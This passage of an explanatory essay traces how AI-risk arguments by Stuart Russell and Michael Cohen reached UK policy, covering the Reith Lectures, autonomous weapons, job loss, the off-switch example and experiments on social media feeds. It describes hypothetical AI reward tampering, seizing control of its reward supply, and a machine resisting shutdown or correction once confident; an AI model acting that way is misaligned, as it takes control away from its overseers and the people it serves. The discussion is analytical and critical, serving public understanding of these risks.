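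Cohen extended the argument to human extinction. He asked MPs to imagine training a dog with treats. The dog learns to do what earns treats, but if it finds the cupboard where its owner keeps them, it can help itself and ignore the owner. He said that a machine much cleverer than people and trained to seek rewards might take control of whatever supplied them, then use all the energy it could find to keep that control, leaving none for humanity.

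Cohen and Osborne had published the reasoning with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in *AI Magazine* the previous August. They imagined a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that passes the number to a machine as its reward. The machine's observations fit two theories. Its reward might depend on the number on the box, or on whatever number is in front of the camera. It can test them by holding a piece of paper with a high number on it in front of the camera. If the reward rises, the machine can get a high reward without improving the world, and its best plan is to make sure nobody ever moves the paper.

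Whether such a plan earns more points than honest work depends on how far ahead the machine plans and how capable it is. Suppose staff give a machine one point for each day of good work, and it earns the point on 95 days in every 100. It could instead spend ten days breaking into the system that awards the points, earning nothing, and then give itself a point every day. Over 100 days, honest work earns 95 points and the break-in earns 90. Over 1,000 days, honest work earns 950 and the break-in earns 990. If a more capable machine needs only one day to break in, it gets 99 points over 100 days by cheating, compared with 95 for honest work.

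The reward-based version is a better reply to LeCun and Pinker than the King Midas story. In Russell's examples the designers forget something, so a critic can reply that they should write a better list of what they want. The staff in Cohen's example may reward exactly the work they want and still lose control, because the machine's goal has become the points rather than the work. They could deduct points for breaking in, but once the machine controls the points, it can cancel the deduction.

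The argument also depends on machines trained with rewards coming to want the rewards themselves, a premise that many alignment researchers reject. Alex Turner had argued in July 2022 that rewards instead strengthen whatever a machine was doing when it received them, which can leave it with habits or goals unrelated to the reward signal. Cohen's dog liked treats before anyone trained it, so the comparison takes the disputed premise for granted. Even if Turner is right, such machines might not be safe, because they could still acquire the wrong goals.

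Osborne and Cohen presented their own research, so their evidence shows that the argument reached Parliament without much help from the books. Cohen did work with Russell at Berkeley, but only after the hearing. Osborne also recommended governing AI case by case, according to its use, which was hard to reconcile with their warning. That approach suits software for hiring or policing, which he had been discussing, but a machine capable of taking over its own supply of rewards might have no single use to regulate. For that danger he cited nuclear weapons as a precedent, since governments had controlled them by agreement, and he hoped they would do the same with advanced AI if they came to see it as a comparable threat.

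## The 2021 Reith Lectures

On 1 December 2021, ten weeks after the government published its *National AI Strategy*, BBC Radio 4 broadcast the first of Stuart Russell's four Reith Lectures, "Living with Artificial Intelligence". The BBC started the series in 1948 in honour of its first director-general, John Reith, and each year it invites a leading figure to explain a subject of public importance. Bertrand Russell gave the first lectures, and later lecturers included Robert Oppenheimer, Stephen Hawking and Lord Rees. Leon Bagrit, an industrialist, had lectured on automation in 1964, but Stuart Russell was the first computer scientist the BBC had chosen, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021).

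In the Reith Lectures, Russell had nearly an hour of radio each week, including questions, and could choose his own examples. Newspapers had given his argument a few paragraphs at a time, sometimes beside a picture of a Terminator. In *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), a notice from UKRI, the public body that funds much of Britain's research, he said that the media mentioned AI constantly but offered few chances to explain it in depth. The BBC also broadcast the lectures on the World Service and put them online, and the science presenters Adam Rutherford and Hannah Fry made a companion series for Radio 4.

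The size of the audience is uncertain. The 9am Wednesday slot would have suited people at home better than most people at work, though anyone could catch up later. The reactions of reviewers, researchers and peers are a better guide to what the lectures achieved.

### What the four lectures were about

| Broadcast in December 2021 | Recorded at | Main subject | Does the main danger come from a wrong objective? |
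|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December | Alan Turing Institute, London | What AI is and why success might be dangerous | Yes |
| 8 December | Whitworth Hall, Manchester | Autonomous weapons | No |
| 15 December | University of Edinburgh | Jobs and the economy | No |
| 22 December | National Innovation Centre for Data, Newcastle | How people could keep control of AI | Yes |

Misspecified objectives were therefore the main subject of about half the series. That estimate is generous, because the first lecture also covered the history of AI back to Aristotle, its successes and failures, and its portrayal in films. BBC Radio 4's synopsis of that lecture, *The Biggest Event in Human History*, connects the title to a line about success in AI that Russell had written with Hawking.

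Russell set out the standard model and illustrated it with King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders enchanted brooms to fetch water but sets no limit. The apprentice better illustrates an error that people could miss in testing, because his order works perfectly until the tub is full, whereas Midas's wish goes wrong at his first meal. According to Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), Russell warned that putting the wrong objective into a superintelligent machine would create "a conflict that we are bound to lose".

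Russell treated machine consciousness as irrelevant, and suggested that general-purpose AI could give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living. He also took up the idea that companies are algorithms for maximising profit. *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, World Socialism's summary of the series in the Socialist Standard, reports that he thought it silly to blame companies for this, because people had written the rules and ought to change them. The comparison gave listeners who doubted that superintelligent machines would ever exist a familiar example of a powerful optimiser.

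### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The second lecture was part of a campaign for a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, which can find, choose and attack human targets without a person supervising them. Russell had been involved in the campaign since about 2014, and in 2017 he helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny drones that kill a regime's opponents. He was optimistic about a ban because governments had already agreed treaties on chemical and biological weapons, landmines and blinding lasers.

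Russell did not oppose defence research in general. He told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that he had made this point in the lecture, and said that people whose taxes pay soldiers to die for them can hardly refuse on moral grounds to help protect those soldiers.

Russell mainly argued that a small group could launch as many autonomous drones as it could afford, whereas an attack with a million piloted drones would need a great many pilots. He told the committee that a drone might eventually cost as little as a landmine, about £6. At that price, a million would cost £6 million. He thought such a swarm could kill as many people as a hydrogen bomb without leaving a radioactive wasteland, and that its owner could pick victims by ethnicity, sex or age. He expected the drones to spread like the AK-47, of which around 100 million are outside government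 hands.

Russell wanted a treaty to ban the manufacture of autonomous weapons, since a factory producing millions of drones would be hard to hide. He did not propose that it stop people copying the software, which a treaty could not do. The treaty could also require piloted drones to have a physical gap between the onboard computer and the firing circuit, so that a software update could not make them autonomous. Terrorists might still convert a few civilian drones, but Russell thought they would gain little by making so few autonomous, because human pilots would be more effective.

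Russell told listeners that Russian commentators had dismissed autonomous weapons as 30 years away, and that three weeks later a Turkish company had built one. The company's weapon was a small drone called the Kargu. In May 2023 the Turkish ambassador told a meeting in Geneva that the Kargu had never been autonomous. Russell had kept a copy of the original advertisements, which promised autonomous attacks on human targets using face recognition. The advertisements are good evidence of the manufacturer's claims but weaker evidence of the drone's abilities.

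A drone that kills everyone its owner wants dead is doing what its owner intended, so none of this depends on a misspecified objective. A listener who heard only this lecture could have come away very worried about AI and in favour of a treaty without hearing why a machine might harm the people who built it.

### Work and the paintbrush

In the third lecture, Russell discussed John Maynard Keynes's idea of technological unemployment, which many economists had dismissed, arguing that new technology creates new jobs. Russell used an analogy that also appears in *Human Compatible* to explain why he disagreed with them. If a paintbrush is only a hair wide, painting a house takes so long that hardly anyone hires a painter. Ordinary brushes make the job affordable, and many people find work as painters. With spray guns, a few painters can paint all the houses people want painted.

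Better tools can raise employment at first and then reduce it. Suppose painting a house takes 1,000 days and only 10 owners in a town can afford it, which makes 10,000 days of work. With better brushes, it takes 10 days and 10,000 owners pay for it, so the work rises to 100,000 days. With spray guns, it takes one day and all 20,000 owners pay for it, but the work falls to 20,000 days. An economist who had seen only the first improvement might conclude that better tools always create jobs.

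Russell expected AGI to reduce employment in virtually every sector, and said he knew of no near-term solution except redistribution. He later wrote that governments planning to retrain everybody as data scientists were missing the point, since the world needs a few million data scientists and a few billion people would like to work. Job loss, like weapons, would remain a problem even if every machine had the right objective, because a machine that did exactly what an employer wanted would be a better replacement for staff than one that did not.

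### Three principles and an off switch

Russell returned to the problem of control in Newcastle. The EU, he said, had asked him whether Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from science fiction, could become real laws. He had replied that they were illogical and unworkable. He proposed three design principles of his own:

1. A machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
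2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them ultimately from human behaviour.

"Behaviour" here includes what people have written as well as what they do. BBC Radio 4's *AI* (2021), the lecture's synopsis, identifies the second principle as the main one. A machine built on the standard model, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, has a reason to stop people from switching it off. If the machine is uncertain about what people want, it can have a reason to let them.

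Suppose a machine is considering an act that it thinks has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. It has three options:

- **Act at once.** The average value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, which is 4.
- **Switch itself off.** The value is 0.
- **Propose the act and let a person decide.** A reliable person allows the act if it is good and switches the machine off if it is bad. The average value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, which is 8.

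The machine does best by letting the person decide, because the person can switch it off and turn a possible −20 into 0. It does this without anyone ordering it to obey or penalising it for disabling people. This approach is more robust than the safeguards Yann LeCun suggested, because an uncertain machine that trusts the person's judgement has no reason to keep them away from its switch, even by a method its designers never thought to penalise.

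But the person may misjudge the act. If they do so with probability *e*, blocking good acts lowers the average payoff by 8*e*, and allowing bad ones lowers it by another 4*e*. Deferring is then worth 8 − 12*e*, which is more than the 4 from acting at once only if *e* is below one third. If the person is wrong 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 6.8, and the machine still leaves the decision to them. If the person is guessing, and so is wrong half the time, deferring is worth only 2, and the machine does better by preventing them from interfering.

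The machine's confidence matters as much as the person's reliability. The next table keeps the same two possible outcomes but varies the probability the machine assigns to the good one.

| Machine's confidence that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate below which deferring is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
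| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | None |

A machine that is certain an act is good gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge, and expects to lose by deferring to anyone else. This creates a tension between Russell's second and third principles. The machine lets people switch it off while it is uncertain, but it becomes less uncertain as it learns about them. This does little harm if it has learned correctly, since people don't need to check a machine that reliably knows what they want. But a machine that has become confident about something false will resist correction just when people most need to correct it.

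The example also assumes that engineers can build the first principle into a machine. They no longer have to list everything people value, but they still have to tell the machine how behaviour relates to preferences. A machine that took behaviour at face value would conclude that a chess player who lost a game had wanted to lose. If engineers get this relationship wrong, the machine can learn the wrong preferences from accurate observations, and more observations will make it more confident in them.

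Greater ability could also weaken the machine's reason to defer. The person in the example understands the act well enough to judge it. If a much more capable machine proposed a plan too complicated for anyone to follow, it might reasonably estimate that the person was guessing. The example also involves only one person, whereas a machine that served everybody would have to decide how to weigh conflicting preferences. Finally, the example assumes that asking does not reduce the payoff. If waiting for an answer reduced it by more than 4, the machine in the original example would act without asking.

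The arithmetic therefore shows that a machine can have a reason of its own to accept being switched off, which is more than the standard model offers. It does not guarantee that a capable machine will have that reason, and Russell did not claim to have solved the problem. In *Politicians must prepare for AI or face the consequences*, a PoliticsHome article he wrote before speaking in Parliament in October 2022, he said that researchers had some ideas for keeping power over more powerful machines but were far from a solution. He added that even provably safe machines would not be enough unless people could also prevent anyone from deploying unsafe ones. A dictator who wanted a swarm of killer drones, for example, would not adopt Russell's principles.

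The Socialist Standard's summary missed how the second principle was supposed to work. It correctly reported that the machine could never assume it knew people's preferences, then added that the machine "must always allow itself to be switched off". Allowing this was an expected result of the design, but the summary presented it as an order. An engineer who knew how to make a highly capable machine obey that order in every situation would already have solved much of the problem.

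Russell thought companies would have a financial reason to adopt his principles, because a disaster would bring bad publicity and compensation claims. But they would also want to reach the market before their competitors, so he thought the industry needed codes of conduct.

### What listeners made of it

*Guilty* (2021), an article from the business think tank Tomorrow's Company, appeared five days after the first lecture. It retold the stories of Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice to argue that the objectives people give AI matter more than its power, then discussed companies that pursue narrow goals and ignore the wider consequences. It used Russell's comparison between companies and algorithms fairly, but it left out half of the misspecification argument, in which the machine's power matters as well as its objective.

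Church Times' *Radio review* (2021) accepted that a machine could pursue an objective too single-mindedly, and cited social media as a case where this had already happened. It also covered a Radio 4 series about people looking for sperm donors online. The review reversed Russell's definition of intelligence to suggest that people are stupid to the extent that they will do anything to achieve their objectives, and compared them to the machines in a horror film. Because Russell had said that such machines were not imminent, the review focused on human behaviour and left his warning about the future largely unexamined.

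Adrian Hilton, who directed an AI institute at the University of Surrey, disputed the warning. In *Teamwork between people and machines crucial to future of AI* (2021), a press release the university issued on the day of the third lecture, he objected to an "implied assumption that we will lose control to machines". He argued that people had the power and the responsibility to design AI so that humans made the final decision whenever human values were involved. In another university release, *Firebreaks to involve human decision making are crucial to safe AI systems*, he criticised the common picture of general-purpose AI as an autonomous system that both thinks of ideas and carries them out.

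Hilton was right that companies can choose whether to build machines that act without approval, and that choice could prevent a lot of harm. But he assumed designers could simply decide to include human control, while Russell was asking why a very capable machine would leave that control in place. Their proposals are closer than Hilton's criticism suggests, because the machine in the off-switch example does leave the final decision to a person, and the arithmetic shows when it would have an incentive to do so. Hilton's colleague Iis Tussyadiah discussed the subject of the third lecture and expected continued demand for people in jobs that depend on emotional and social relations.

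Prospect's reviewer, who had attended the first lecture in London, gave the fullest account of the argument and added a new example from Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist in Berlin. Rahwan had imagined telling a machine to sell more IVF treatment. The machine might learn to persuade people to put off having children, so that more of them would need IVF later. Rahwan pointed out that only a very villainous person would think of this, and that the machine's builders might not know it was happening. The example involves neither a robot nor a superintelligence, and unlike the cancer machine, this one could keep going for years before anyone noticed.

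The same reviewer also brought back the paper-clip factory, perhaps because Nick Bostrom was in the audience, and Steven Pinker's objection that such a machine would be too stupid to be dangerous. The reviewer did not think Pinker was necessarily right, but used the objection to question what Russell meant by intelligence. The reviewer argued that no known mind is a set of separate abilities that an engineer could add or leave out, so a machine with every human ability might also need feelings and empathy. Melanie Mitchell made a similar argument in 2019. The reviewer also asked why anyone would want one machine that could build bridges, cook dinner and run an election when separate tools might do.

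That question is useful for governments, which could encourage companies to build narrower systems. It is less reassuring about what companies will actually build. Russell said general-purpose AI had been the field's goal since the beginning, and a company that could sell one system for every task would have an obvious commercial reason to build it. The reviewer asked whether Russell's remedy would work, noted that most of Asimov's robot stories were about rules going wrong, and suggested studying machines as biologists study animals. Russell's remedy differed from Asimov's fixed rules, however, because he wanted machines to remain unsure of what people wanted.

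The harshest response came from Keith Scott of De Montfort University in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, a paper about the second lecture that he presented at a conference on cyber warfare. He complained that the BBC had promised a lecture on the future role of AI in warfare but broadcast a case against autonomous weapons. He thought armies were more likely to use AI to maintain vehicles, manage supplies and sort through information. According to a history he cited, combat troops made up only 11 per cent of American army strength in Iraq in 2005. He also objected that Russell had never worked with the military, and that the prestige of the Reith Lectures made a campaigner look like the accepted authority.

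Scott timed the programme and found that Russell spoke for 74 per cent of it. Ten other contributors shared about seven minutes. Three of them worked in defence: an air commodore at the Ministry of Defence, the head of the AI laboratory at the ministry's research agency, and a director at Fujitsu's defence business. Together these three had about two-thirds of the seven minutes. The BBC had therefore made sure that people from the military and the defence industry were heard, but their questions averaged about a minute and a half, too short to be much of a reply to a 43-minute lecture.

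The complaint about balance is stronger than Scott's case against a ban. Scott argued that Britain's adversaries would be less scrupulous, and that stopping research would prevent Britain from learning how to defend itself. Russell replies that an army that develops these weapons should not expect to be the only one that has them. He calls that expectation the "sole ownership fallacy". His proposed ban would also apply to manufacturing weapons rather than studying the software. Scott conceded that Russell was not wrong about the risks.

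Other coverage conveyed less of the argument. MailOnline's programme listing, *The Reith Lectures Radio 4, 9am* (2021), advertised a discussion of AI's successes, failures and risks. *The most profound change in human history*, from The Day, a news service for schools, called the first lecture "an explosive warning". A column from APC, an international digital-rights network, used the series as a starting point to discuss living with change, and advised that people would have to learn to live with Covid.

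In the Newcastle lecture, Russell argued that the field should abandon the way it had always built AI. UKRI called the lecture "fascinating", and its representative then spoke about supporting the government's AI strategy and realising the technology's potential across society and the economy. UKRI's notice included no commitment to pay for different research, though Russell's argument could have been a reason to do so.

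### From the radio to Parliament

Two peers who discussed autonomous weapons in the House of Lords debate of 25 May 2022 did not mention Russell, though the debate was a likely place to notice any quick effect of the lectures on how peers talked about AI. Lord Browne, who had declared a post at CSER, spoke about these weapons at length. Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate* (2022) records that he recommended an episode of the podcast *Stories of Our Times*, in which two retired generals discussed killer robots, as "compulsory listening" for MPs. The Bishop of Oxford called for a UN treaty to limit killer robots. His speech, reproduced in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford speaks in a debate on artificial intelligence* (2022), does not mention the lectures either.

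Both men wanted something close to what Russell wanted, and both had other reasons for it. The bishop based his appeal on the principle in the Lords' 2018 report that nobody should give AI the power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. Browne recalled that the committee behind that report had thought autonomous weapons deserved their own inquiry. The inquiry the Lords later held therefore followed up a suggestion made more than three years before Russell's lecture.

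Browne did touch on the rest of the argument, saying that weapons "not aligned with our values" could not defend those values and warning that AGI might develop faster than people could keep up with. But his main example of a machine causing injustice was Horizon, the faulty accounting software that the Post Office used to prosecute more than 900 sub-postmasters. Courts had presumed that the computer was working properly. Horizon failed at its task, so although the case is a powerful argument against trusting machines too much, it does not illustrate Russell's worry about machines that succeed at the wrong task.

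Russell's reputation continued to grow. He received an OBE in the year of the lectures, and the Bennett School's *Stuart Russell*, a Cambridge biography, mentions the OBE and the lectures together. He discussed AI on a World Economic Forum podcast, and the transcript in eTrade for all's *The promises and perils of AI* lists the Reith Lectures among its references. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) interviewed him in *Rethinking the purpose of AI with Stuart Russell* (2022), four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ulrike Franke, an ECFR specialist in the future of war, had been a guest on BBC Radio 4's *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI*, the companion to the lectures, but there is no sign that her appearance led to ECFR's invitation to Russell.

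An invitation from Lord McFall, who presides over the House of Lords as Lord Speaker, brought Russell closest to legislators. He was due to lecture in Parliament on "AI: Promise and Peril" on 18 October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT was released. In an article beforehand, he explained the standard model using the example of a self-driving car that takes a passenger to Heathrow or suggests the train. He called most of the more than 300 existing sets of AI principles bland platitudes, and accused governments, including Britain's, of having "hemmed and hawed" over autonomous weapons. He also told politicians directly that humans might lose control over their own future, which was the core of his first Reith Lecture.

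McFall returned to the subject the next year in a PoliticsHome article, *The House of Lords is ideally placed to answer the challenges posed*. He reminded readers that he had invited Russell, and asked how people could align the goals of superintelligent computers with the values of civilisation. He called this the most chilling question AI raised. By then he was writing about chatbots, a fake photograph of the Pope in a puffa jacket and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He said the issue "flew under the radar" for years. Politicians had probably paid it little attention, although it had recently been the subject of the Reith Lectures.

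In 2023 Russell gave evidence to the Lords committee on AI in weapons, and he later appeared before UK Parliament again for a session on emerging AI risks. The clearest reference to the lectures in Hansard came on 19 April 2024, when peers debated the weapons committee's report. Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the committee, said that Russell's 2021 Reith Lecture had "painted a stark picture" of scalable weapons capable of destruction on a mass scale, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). He named the lecture and repeated its main argument, so there is little doubt that he took the example from it. But he had led the Lords' work on AI since 2017 and had questioned Russell at a committee hearing ten months before the debate, so the lecture did not introduce him to the subject.

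In the same debate, Browne pressed the minister to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. According to Parallel Parliament, he relied on Russell's warning, in evidence to the committee, that vague definitions were hindering international cooperation. Browne had not mentioned Russell in 2022, and he seems to have found Russell's answers to the committee more useful than his Reith Lectures.

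The government had not accepted Russell's main proposal. Clement-Jones complained that Britain had still not endorsed limits on autonomous weapons, although it had supported a UN resolution in November 2023 that began consultations on them. In June 2025 an MP asked whether the rules on such weapons were adequate. Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, began his answer by describing the government's plans to use networks of "crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems", according to Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

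## Social media as the everyday example, and what tests of it found

Lord Clement-Jones remembered the Reith Lectures for their warning about weapons. Several journalists highlighted Russell's remarks about social media, his main evidence that misspecified objectives were already doing harm. Platforms set their recommender systems to maximise clicks or time spent, which are far easier to measure than whether a post was worth reading.

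Russell claimed that recommender systems promote material users would not endorse if asked, and that these systems change users to make their clicks easier to predict. The two claims need separate tests, because a system could exploit people's weakness for angry posts without making anyone angrier in the long run.

The more dramatic claim was that recommender systems change their users. In *Human Compatible*, Russell listed the consequences as the resurgence of fascism, the breakdown of the social contract behind democracies, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. In April 2021, a reader quoted this passage in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, and asked whether anyone could show that they were already changing people in this way.

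### How a feed could change its users

Russell explained the mechanism most fully in his World Economic Forum interview, which eTrade for all reproduced. The software has no concept of a person, only a record of perhaps the last 1,000 posts it showed somebody and whether they clicked on each one. From many such records it learns a rule, called a policy, for choosing the next post. If engineers train it to raise the long-term click rate, it can learn to show posts that get few clicks now but lead to more later.

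Suppose a user with broad interests clicks on 10 per cent of the posts in a varied feed, because the system often picks the wrong subject. The user clicks on only 5 per cent of angry posts from one side of politics, but seeing 100 of them would turn the user into a loyal partisan who clicks on 20 per cent. A system that considers only the next click keeps the feed varied, but one that plans over 1,000 posts shows the angry ones. They bring 185 clicks, 5 from the first 100 posts and 180 from the other 900, compared with 100 from the varied feed.

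This works only if people are easy enough to change. If 100 angry posts raised the user's rate to just 8 per cent, the varied feed would always do better, however far ahead the system planned. The reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had a similar doubt, because changing people seemed so hard that random noise, and the larger gains from showing people what they already liked, would swamp any benefit. The reader also pointed out that introducing somebody to a new YouTube channel may bring more clicks without changing what that person wants.

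Russell's argument also depends on extreme users being more predictable than moderate ones. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee that July, he based this on "common sense" and offered no measurement. But someone who watches only gardening videos is also easy to predict, so predictability alone does not explain why a system would push people towards political extremes.

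### How certain Russell sounded

Russell was more cautious in some settings than in others. When asked in the Forum interview how AI drives polarisation, he said that "we actually don't know the answer", because the companies kept the data to themselves. Even Facebook's own oversight board could not see it. He called the available evidence suggestive but not conclusive. On its page for the interview, the World Economic Forum (2022) highlighted a stronger line, that hundreds of nudges a day can move people's beliefs a long way.

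The press mostly repeated the confident version of Russell's claim. In October 2021, the Guardian's *'Yeah, we're spooked'* (Davis, 2021) reported his view that algorithms were brainwashing users to make them more predictable. The New Statesman's review of the first Reith Lecture (2021) quoted his account of software learning to modify the user's mind and added, "We've all witnessed the results." Computing's *Social media* repeated the account for technology workers, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute repeated it for readers interested in AI ethics. Neither readership would have learned from the quotations alone that Russell was describing a hypothesis.

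Russell was more careful in his July 2023 testimony, saying that theory and simulations "suggest" that recommender systems manipulate users. He told senators that the European Parliament had recently voted to classify social media recommender systems as "high risk", partly because of this concern. The vote is weak evidence of Russell's influence, because it settled only the Parliament's negotiating position on the AI Act and legislators had many other reasons to distrust social media. By December he had dropped the qualification, writing in the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) for a Senate forum on AI that recommender systems "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies".

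### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) ran the best test of whether feeds promote material that users would not endorse, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. By then Twitter's objective was broader than clicks. Its system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether somebody would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes, but none of them measured whether people were glad to have seen the tweet.

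In February 2023 Milli and her colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's system had chosen for each user. For a baseline, the researchers gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets whatever the software does. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

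The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is medium.

| Participants' ratings | Twitter's selection compared with the newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | 0.47 higher |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | 0.75 higher |
| Hostility towards the other political side | 0.24 higher |
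| Reader's feelings about the other side | 0.17 worse |
| Wanting to see such tweets, for all tweets | 0.06 higher |
| Wanting to see such tweets, for political tweets | 0.18 lower |

These results support Russell's claim for politics but not for the feed as a whole. Users slightly preferred Twitter's selection overall, but they liked the political tweets it chose less than those they would have seen without it. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so the system was meeting its objective while choosing political tweets that users said they did not want.

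Milli and her colleagues then simulated a feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see out of roughly 20. This feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other side and hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A company that switched from engagement to stated preferences would correct one fault in its objective, but might leave people hearing less from their opponents. It might do better than the simulation because it would have millions of tweets to choose from.

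The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and their feeds were recorded only once. Russell's research centre at Berkeley paid for the study, but the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and published their data. They had predicted that Twitter's selection would make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, but reported that it increased all four emotions.

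### Whether feeds change people

Russell's testimony cited a simulation he had helped to design. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) created artificial users whose tastes shifted with what they saw. A recommender system that planned for long-term engagement drove the whole group's tastes towards the same point. With random recommendations, tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

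A system that considered only the next choice also pushed tastes together, though less strongly. On the researchers' measure of unwanted change, the long-term system scored 35 per cent worse than this one, which scored 40 per cent worse than a system penalised for shifting tastes. So a company could not solve the problem just by stopping its software from planning ahead.

The simulation shows that software can learn to change users' tastes when those tastes are easy enough to move. The researchers built the changeable tastes into the artificial users, so the result is not evidence that real people's tastes are like that. They acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice.

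Research on YouTube gave Russell less support. Many people had suspected that its recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme political videos. But in the later studies that Milli and colleagues reviewed, viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other websites, which suggests that many had sought them out. Earlier recommendations could still have influenced which channels they subscribed to.

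Experiments on real feeds can test the effect more directly. In his July testimony, Russell complained that secrecy at social media companies made large-scale experiments impossible. Two days after the hearing, *Science* and *Nature* published four studies of the 2020 US election that academics had carried out with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), Meta could not censor the findings, though the academics depended on its cooperation.

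Two later teams experimented on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the algorithmic feed.

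| Platform and year | Participants | Length | Change to the feed | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 23,000 and 21,000 | Three months | Newest posts first instead of the algorithmic feed | No significant effect on polarisation |
| X, 2023 | 4,965 | Seven weeks | Algorithm switched on or off | Switching it on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations to the right; switching it off had no significant effect |
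| X, 2024 | 1,256 | Ten days, with the change in the last seven | Hostile political posts moved down or up | Warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 points out of 100 or fell by 2.5 |

Axios reported the Facebook result under the headline *New research suggests Facebook algorithm doesn't drive polarization* (2023), which goes further than the experiment did. The new feed changed several things at once, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary of the study. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but Facebook users saw less uncivil content. The effects of some of these changes may have cancelled each other out. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* describes other experiments in the project that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded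 sources. These also left political attitudes unchanged.

Gauthier and his colleagues found another reason for caution about the Facebook experiment, which had removed an algorithm from people already used to it. On X, people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more likely to follow conservative activists. Someone who follows an activist still sees that activist's posts after turning the algorithm off, so turning it off may not undo the effect of turning it on. However, only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed at the start, and people who choose it may respond differently from everyone else.

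The study shows that a feed can change people's opinions within weeks, but not quite in the way Russell described. If the software were driving each person towards the nearest extreme, Democrats and Republicans should have moved apart, but the shift seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents. The algorithm also had no significant effect on hostility between the parties.

Piccardi and colleagues did change that hostility. They used a language model to identify posts that combined several warning signs, such as contempt for the other party and support for undemocratic practices, then moved these posts down some people's feeds and added them to others'. They compared the effect to about three years of change in American attitudes. The estimates were imprecise, and the increase in warmth could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points. Anger and sadness also changed while people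 were scrolling, but the survey afterwards found no detectable change.

Their engagement figures fit Russell's account poorly. Moving the hostile posts had no significant effect on how often people shared or liked posts, or on how long they spent on X. Hostile political posts also got no more engagement than moderate political ones. But political posts as a whole got more engagement than other posts, so a system that maximised engagement would probably still promote hostile posts along with other political ones.

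None of these experiments measured whether people became easier to predict, which is the central part of Russell's claim about changing users. A direct test would randomly assign people to a system that plans for long-term clicks or one that considers only the next click, then compare how accurately researchers could predict each group's behaviour. Platforms could easily run this test, but outsiders would struggle to. So far, the evidence supports the claim that feeds promote political material users do not want, and shows that what people see can change their views. It does not establish whether recommender systems learn to change people because predictable users click more.

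Short experiments could also miss a real effect. A feed that reduced warmth towards the other party by a tenth of a point each week would look harmless in a ten-day study, but the fall would reach 26 points after five years if nothing offset it.

Effects on society as a whole are even harder to detect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding social media recommendation algorithms* describes how American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts attracted more attention. Everyone in an experiment has the same politicians, whichever feed they use, so comparing the groups cannot reveal this effect. These possibilities are reasons to run longer studies and compare whole communities, but they aren't evidence that the undetected effects exist, since people might also get used to a feed and respond to it less.

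### A technical mistake or a business decision

On the day of Russell's third Reith Lecture, Dubhashi and Lappin (2021) argued in *Scared about the threat of AI?* that it was the technology giants that needed reining in. They agreed that social media algorithms spread extremism but thought an existential threat from AI was unlikely and far off. American senators were also focusing on the companies that month, looking for ways to hold platforms accountable for putting engagement and the advertising revenue it brings ahead of preventing harm to users, according to Nextgov's *Senate Hearing Tackles Harms Caused by Social Media Algorithms* (2021).

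If a company knows that its feed makes people angry and keeps it because anger is profitable, the software is pursuing the objective the company wants, like the drones in Russell's lecture on weapons. The public then needs protection from the company, which better methods for specifying objectives would not provide.

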